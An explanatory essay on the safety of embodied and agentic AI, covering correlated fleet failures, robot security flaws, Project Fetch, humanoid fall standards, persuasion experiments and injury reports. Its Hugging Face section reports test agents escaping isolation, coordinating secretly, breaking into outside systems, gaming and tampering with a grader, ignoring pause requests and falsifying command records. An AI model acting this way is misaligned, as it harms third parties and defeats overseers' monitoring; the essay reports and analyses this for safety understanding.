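Suppose a company runs 1,000 two-armed robots that stack boxes beside human workers. An engineer prepares a new version of their model, but some of the training recordings contain wrong distances for people wearing dark gloves, because of a mistake rather than an attack. The new version handles boxes well but overestimates the distance to dark-gloved hands by 20 centimetres.

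1. **Cloud and data.** The company sends out the update. Each robot checks a digital signature to confirm that the update came from the company, which blocks forgeries but not the company's own mistakes. Trying the new version on ten robots first might reveal the problem. A robot that operates offline would not receive the update, but it would miss future repairs too. Disconnecting it after the update has arrived leaves the fault in place.
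2. **Algorithm and decision.** A worker in dark gloves reaches for a fallen label, and the model plans a movement through her hand. *From bits to atoms* recommends that independent programs check what a language model proposes before a robot acts on it. If the checking program uses the same wrong distance, it will approve the movement. A separate distance sensor would show a disagreement, and the robot could slow down or ask for help.
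3. **System and middleware.** The middleware confirms that the planning program has permission to move the arm, which it does. Another filter blocks commands that exceed limits on speed, force or reach, but this is an ordinary movement at an ordinary speed. Engineers can't keep adding checks here, because each one takes time and a late command can be dangerous too.
4. **Physical interaction.** The arm touches her hand. If the motors stop at a low force, she gets a bump. Otherwise, a colleague can press an emergency stop button on the robot. The button should work even if the robot's main controller has failed, so it must do more than send a request to the faulty program.

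The last two safeguards don't depend on the model being right, but they act late. The force limit works only after contact, and the button requires someone to notice the problem in time. Neither would help much if the robot were pouring boiling water, since the water could scald someone without the arm touching them.

Several safeguards give much less protection if they share a weakness. Suppose each of four safeguards misses one dangerous movement in ten. If they fail independently, one dangerous movement in 10,000 (0.1⁴) gets past all four. If three of them rely on the same distance estimate and always fail together, they count as one safeguard, and one in 100 (0.1²) gets through.

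### One update for a whole fleet

The engineer's mistake reached all 1,000 robots. Mechanical wear is different, because a loose bolt in one robot doesn't loosen bolts in the others. When robots share a model or an update, their software failures are *correlated*, meaning that if one robot has the fault, the others probably have it too.

Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, but it changes how they are distributed. If *n* robots each have a probability *p* of failing in a given month, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then

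average = *np* and standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

With 1,000 robots and a 1% chance of failure, the average is always ten.

| Correlation | Standard deviation | What the owner would see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Around ten failures in almost every month |
| 0.1 | 32 | Mostly milder months, with occasional very bad ones |
| 1 | 99 | No failures in 99 months out of 100, and 1,000 in the other |

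The bottom row also shows why a record without failures can mislead. A month of work by the fleet amounts to 1,000 tests if the robots fail independently, but only one if they all fail together. Keeping 20 spare robots would prepare an owner well for independent failures but not for a shared one, because the spares would have the same fault.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. The faulty model in the example is dangerous only when someone in dark gloves reaches past a robot, so the injuries would not all happen at once. A remote command that every robot obeyed immediately would come much closer to a correlation of 1. Sharing software also has a large advantage, because one corrected update can repair every robot still connected.

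Claim 5 of the robot image is that each body holds one mind. Shared faults are evidence against it, because destroying the robot that hurt the worker would leave 999 others with the same fault.

Sharing a model doesn't make 1,000 robots one mind, because the copies can run separately and exchange no messages. The robots may all have the same fault without coordinating, just as clocks from one factory may all run five minutes slow. To act together against people, they would also need a common goal and some way to coordinate.

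### Break-ins

An intruder could deliberately do what the engineer did by accident. The intruder could also be an AI agent, since AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026.

Researchers have found security flaws in commercial robot controllers that could let an outsider change a robot's movements. Others have found flaws in the security tools of ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, and its maintainers responded with fixes. Researchers have also gotten language models that control robots, including wheeled and four-legged ones, to accept harmful instructions.

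These findings show that a break-in can have physical results, but not how often it will. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 500 papers about attacks and defences, many of them from research on AI without a body. About half of the camera attacks it lists altered only digital images, and several of the others took place in driving simulators. An attack that works in a simulator may fail in rain or against a robot with a second sensor.

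### Project Fetch

An AI with access to a robot would still have to work out how to operate it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude, the company's AI model, helps people do this. Eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, had one day in August 2025 to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. The organisers randomly split them into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude.

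The teams first steered the robots with the manufacturer's controller to get used to them. They then had to connect their own computers to the robots, read data from the camera and the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer the robot. Finally, they had to write a program that would let the robot find and fetch the ball without human control.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The other team believed some incorrect information it found online, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime, so the organisers later gave it a hint. Once that team was getting pictures from the camera, it wrote its steering program faster than the team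 with Claude. Neither team got a robot to fetch the ball by itself, although the robot dog programmed with Claude's help could find the ball and push it around.

The day also produced a small example of a software fault with a physical result. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The people on the team had made an arithmetic mistake, and the robot carried out their command correctly. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone.

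Anthropic acknowledges that two teams on one day are a very small sample. The participants were also its own employees, who normally use Claude every day. Working without Claude probably slowed the second team more than it would have slowed people who had never relied on it, so the measured benefit may be too large.

The company repeated most of the tasks without human teams less than a year later. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes three trials in which Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, worked alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task.

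| | Time for the four tasks that both teams had completed | Total lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The model available in August 2025 could not do these tasks alone. It got stuck connecting to the robot, as the team without Claude had. Anthropic made no special effort after that to improve its models at robotics. Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general improvements in the models, so a company can make its AI better at operating robots without intending to.

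Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. People using the hand controller managed this after some practice by watching where the ball went and correcting each push. The tasks also didn't require the model to control the robot's legs directly, which is a much harder problem.

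The experiments are good evidence that an AI can quickly learn to use an unfamiliar robot that someone has connected to its computer, though they aren't evidence that it could break into one. They also weaken the idea that a bodiless AI would need months of specialised training before it could use a robot at all.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Switching off the robot dog was a good way to stop it because its body was close to the ground. A humanoid needs power to keep its balance, so switching it off could make it fall on someone. It would topple if brakes locked its joints in mid-step, or crumple if its joints went limp.

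A simple calculation gives an idea of the danger. Treat the robot as a rigid, evenly built pole of height *h* that tips over around its feet. Its top reaches the floor at a speed of

*v* = √(3*gh*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. If the robot started 5 degrees from vertical, a person beside it would have a little over a second to move. A real humanoid would probably bend as it fell and land less hard, but Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some models weigh nearly 200 pounds, or about 90 kilograms.

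Balance also creates a security problem. Cutting the power can stop a factory arm even if an intruder controls all its software. A humanoid that has to lower itself gently needs working sensors, motors and balance software to stop safely. An attack or a faulty update could disable that safe stop, unless engineers keep a simple balance program separate from the rest of the software.

Manufacturers are trying several ways to reduce the danger of falls. Neura Robotics, a German company, told Mint that after a fault such as a dead knee joint, its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses straight down onto itself. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, so its center of gravity is low and it doesn't need to balance.

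Nvidia has announced a system that uses sensor data to decide when a humanoid must stop. Amit Goel, a director at the company, said the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. This communication helps the safety program tell harmless movements from dangerous ones, but the more it relies on information from the main program, the more likely both programs are to make the same mistake.

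#### What the draft standard covers

ISO's unfinished standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill a gap left by three existing standards. According to the proposal for it, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories.

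ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are developing the new ISO safety standard for humanoid robots. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. The committee's draft instead covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes four-legged robots but excludes a humanoid on a stable wheeled base. For the experts on falls, claim 2 of the robot image therefore identifies the wrong feature, because the danger comes from the need to balance, which many humanoids share, rather than from human shape.

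The draft doesn't cover homes, military robots, or the hazards of carrying loads such as molten metal or acid. ISO plans a second part on how to install balancing robots safely in a workplace. Compliance will be voluntary unless a law refers to the standard, though Franklin expects customers and regulators to demand certification.

Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes a framework of six groups of standards, one of them on safety and ethics. In December 2026 China's government proposed a mandatory ethics standard, which deals mainly with matters such as privacy and emotional dependence. According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), it would also give every robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier. Although the identifier wouldn't prevent falls, it could help investigators find all the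 robots that had received a faulty update.

Some factories meanwhile rely on a much older safeguard, a physical barrier. According to Mint, robots made by the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts plant. The cage protects people outside it even if every program in the robot fails, but it also removes much of the benefit of a human-shaped machine, which was supposed to work in the same places as people.

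## Where AI has caused harm so far, with and without bodies

A cage can protect factory workers from a robot, but it can't stop an AI system that does harm from a distant server. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This is one of the best-documented cases of AI agents doing harm that nobody had ordered, and it involved no robots.

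### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used a very difficult test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and set up a message board, where they shared what they had found.

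The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Stuck agents rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, and some looked on other companies' computers.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own programs on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Later they gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. OpenAI's agents had also entered other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

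The danger was hard to see, contrary to claim 4 of the robot image. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the board.

OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's marking program worked so that they could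 trick it or tamper with it.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they expected the marking program to reject an answer if it detected the cheating. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores.

This is very different from a machine that hates people. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI published a month later, doesn't support Fortune's suggestion that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent described the attack as arguably unauthorised and carried on to get a solution. Another held off on an unauthorised step until a third told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

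The agents were therefore misaligned, but they were not attempting an AI takeover. They resembled Skynet in how they worked together. Nobody had set them up to coordinate, yet they divided up the work, adopted one another's goals and recruited volunteers to end their own test runs for the benefit of the group. Stopping any one of them would have left hundreds of others at work. But they also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause, so they weren't a single mind.

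Both reports rely on OpenAI's records, and Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted the outside investigation to 7–13 July. Greenblatt adds that the investigators did not examine how far the break-in went or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators took no payment and read the agents' original reasoning, so their account of what the agents did that week is fairly reliable, but information about the damage comes mainly from the companies involved.

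### Accidents in testing and deliberate misuse

The attack was an accident in the sense that no person ordered it. Anthropic disclosed similar accidents in July 2026, saying its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Not all of these were break-ins, since the total includes agents that faked their results or acted against their users' intentions.

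In deliberate misuse, by contrast, a person chooses the harm and the AI system helps carry it out. A fraudster who has a chatbot write emails to pensioners, for example, is misusing a system that follows instructions. Better isolation during tests wouldn't stop the fraudster. Checking customers' identities might, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents.

Accidents in testing can show what people who misuse AI might soon be able to do. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. A person could then order the kind of attack that OpenAI's agents carried out without being asked. But a crime that a person directs is little evidence of what the AI would do if left alone.

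The accidents may also make the AI that most people use seem more dangerous than it is. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and it was working on tasks that may have had no solution. But Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, so the behaviour was not confined to one unusual system.

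### How well AI persuades people

An AI could also do harm by persuading people, which is how a system without a body would have to recruit the human allies in Karnofsky's scenario. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

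| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last lead uses only the AI conversations from the coached debaters' own experiment, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

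AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive the conversation was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

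This suggests that a humanoid body might not make an AI more persuasive. A robot speaking 150 words a minute would need about two minutes to say 294 words, so it would lose much of the advantage that text gives it. Its physical presence might make up for that by building trust, but the experiments covered only text.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

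The donations show that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers. They are much weaker evidence of political power. Giving away part of a small bonus is easier than changing a vote or breaking a law, and no opponent argued that participants should keep the money. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas a political campaign first has to get people to talk to it.

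The effects faded too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that relied on an ally to keep a secret for a year would need much more lasting influence, though repeated conversations might provide it.

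The number of conversations could matter more than how persuasive each one is. At 14.7 pence more per person, an AI would need about 6.8 million conversations to raise £1 million more than the canvassers would. At ten minutes each, those conversations would take canvassers more than a million hours, but an AI company could run them in parallel. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could therefore pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue. People would hold that power even if the AI had no goals of its own.

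The experiments measured what AI can do, and one of them benefited a charity, so they don't count as harms. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with voters. That would be deliberate misuse, but a report that an operation exists doesn't show how many people it persuaded.

### Injuries and near misses with humanoids

In a viral video from China, a Unitree G1 humanoid performing martial arts at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang struck a boy. According to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, it kicked him in the stomach and left him writhing on the ground, but he was not seriously injured. His mother complained that the staff were slow to react.

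Nobody has established what caused the robot's kick, according to the Greek news site Enikos, citing the New York Post. Enikos also reports that the robot briefly lost its balance after the kick, stepped back and continued its routine. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, writes that organisers of such shows program the moves in advance, and that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. The parents alleged that staff were controlling the robot, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español (2026). Both accounts could be true, because an operator can trigger a rehearsed move.

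Neither explanation involves the robot targeting the boy. It would probably have kicked the same way with nobody there, and a rope barrier two metres from the robot would have protected him. Some viewers saw it differently, including one who wrote that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing" and that the *Terminator* films were right.

The table sets this case beside other reports of humanoids and robot events.

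| Event | Result | Likely or reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Show in Xinjiang, June 2026 | A kick hurt a boy, though not seriously | Rehearsed move, an operator, or both |
| Festival in Shanxi, March 2026 | A G1's swinging arm injured a child | The robot was performing a dance routine |
| Robot games in China | A robot ran into a spectator | The robot left its track; reason unclear |
| School sports day in Xinjiang, May 2026 | No reported injury | The robot tripped and kept kicking |
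| Laboratory test in China, September 2026 | A robot kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand | Apparent malfunction |
| Figure's premises, 2025 | Alleged near miss with an employee | Alleged malfunction |

Lim's article describes the Shanxi and robot-games cases in only a sentence each. The laboratory case comes from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026), which is also very brief. It describes the kick, which could be a scene in a film, only as an apparent malfunction by a machine that was supposed to mimic human movements.

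The most serious claims about a humanoid's strength come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* details his allegations.

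Gruendel says he measured the force of a robot's blows in July 2025. He alleges that it moved at superhuman speed and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. According to the lawsuit, Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents when he arrived and later largely abandoned a project to add an emergency stop button.

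Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are falsehoods it will discredit in court. If his measurements are right, they show how much harm a blow could do but not how often a robot would strike anyone. The refrigerator incident would be stronger evidence of danger to people, because it allegedly happened during ordinary work with an employee standing nearby, though even Gruendel attributes it to a malfunction.

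None of these reports describes a humanoid harming someone to pursue its own goal. The injuries fit claims 2 and 3 of the robot image, because human-shaped bodies struck people, but they don't support the idea of a robot that turns against people. The Hugging Face attack, which involved no bodies, is closer to that idea.

| What directed the harm | AI without a body | AI or robot with a body |
|---|---|---|
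| A person | Reported influence operations | Attack drones in the war in Ukraine |
| A fault or a rehearsed movement | A chatbot's mistake about a drug dose, for example | The blows to children in Xinjiang and Shanxi |
| An AI system's unintended goal | The attack on Hugging Face | No humanoid case in these reports |

### How much exposure lies behind each record

Raw incident counts can't show whether humanoids are safer than chatbots, because far fewer people encounter humanoids. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 20,000 for every humanoid shipped since the start of 2024.

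Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming each user in a given week, and each humanoid has the same chance of seriously harming someone. OpenAI's users would suffer 1,200 such harms a week, while a fleet of 55,000 humanoids would cause about one every 18 weeks. A newspaper reader might conclude that humanoids were much safer, although the risk per user and per robot was the same.

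A record with no deaths is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Let *p* be the chance that a robot kills someone in a year of use near people, and *N* the total number of such years in the record. If the risk is the same in each year and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no deaths is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that the record can't rule out at the usual 95% level of confidence:

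*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *N*.

Humanoids shipped since the start of 2024 would have accumulated roughly 40,000 robot-years of use by the end of September 2026 if each had run continuously since leaving the factory. Actual use near people must be much smaller, since many robots stand idle, work behind barriers or perform for a few minutes at a time. The table assumes, for illustration, that no humanoid killed anyone in that period.

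| Robot-years near people | Highest yearly risk per robot not ruled out | Deaths a year at that risk with ten million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.0075% | 750 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 7,500 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 75,000 |

These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. The calculation shows only that a few years with a small fleet can't establish that a large fleet would be safe.

The reports are an uneven sample. An accident at a public show is likely to end up on video, while one in a laboratory may never become public, especially if the company doesn't record it. Some collections also mix injuries with claims about risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry for the Figure dispute, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), describes an alleged risk rather than an injury.

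The reported injuries happened at public events, where robots mostly perform rehearsed routines, so they are weak evidence of how a humanoid controlled by a vision-language-action model would behave in someone's kitchen. Such a robot might notice a child whom a robot following a routine would kick, but it might also make mistakes that a robot following a routine could not.

OpenAI's 1.2 billion users are a poor basis for judging the Hugging Face attack too. They weren't running the internal model that did most of the damage, so dividing one attack by 1.2 billion would make such agents look far too safe. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but counting 700 independent failures would also be misleading, because the agents read one another's messages and most ran on the same model. The attack is closer to one large correlated failure, like a faulty update that reaches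 a whole fleet of robots.

### What past incidents can show about more capable AI

More data would improve the estimates for today's systems, but those estimates would still be a weak guide to far more capable ones. An AI that can't seize power will leave a record with no successful attempts, and perhaps no attempts at all, whether or not it would seize power if it could. The absence of an AI takeover so far therefore provides almost no evidence about whether developers are building AI that would seize power once it was able to.

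Actual incidents are more informative because they show what a system does when it gets an opportunity. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents trained to complete tasks may break into other people's computers for a better score. How far this applies to later models is unclear. OpenAI says that, in response, it is changing how it trains, monitors and isolates agents. Those changes could stop this behavior in later models or only make it less visible.

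Some of OpenAI's agents learned to run one command while making a record show the output of another. The cases that investigators found were tests that were easy to notice, and Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A more capable system with the same tendencies might leave fewer traces, so a few years without another such attack could mean either that the agents had become safer or that people had become worse at catching them.

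One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might also be the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. Such a warning requires a system capable enough to do damage but not capable enough to avoid discovery, and nobody knows how long AI will stay in that range.

Years of safe operation with one model would also be poor evidence about how safe a humanoid will be with a new one, even if its body never changes. A robot that is harmless because it can't open a door or recover from a fall may become more dangerous when a better model lets it do both, though the same update could also make it better at avoiding people. A company could install the new model on its whole fleet in a day.
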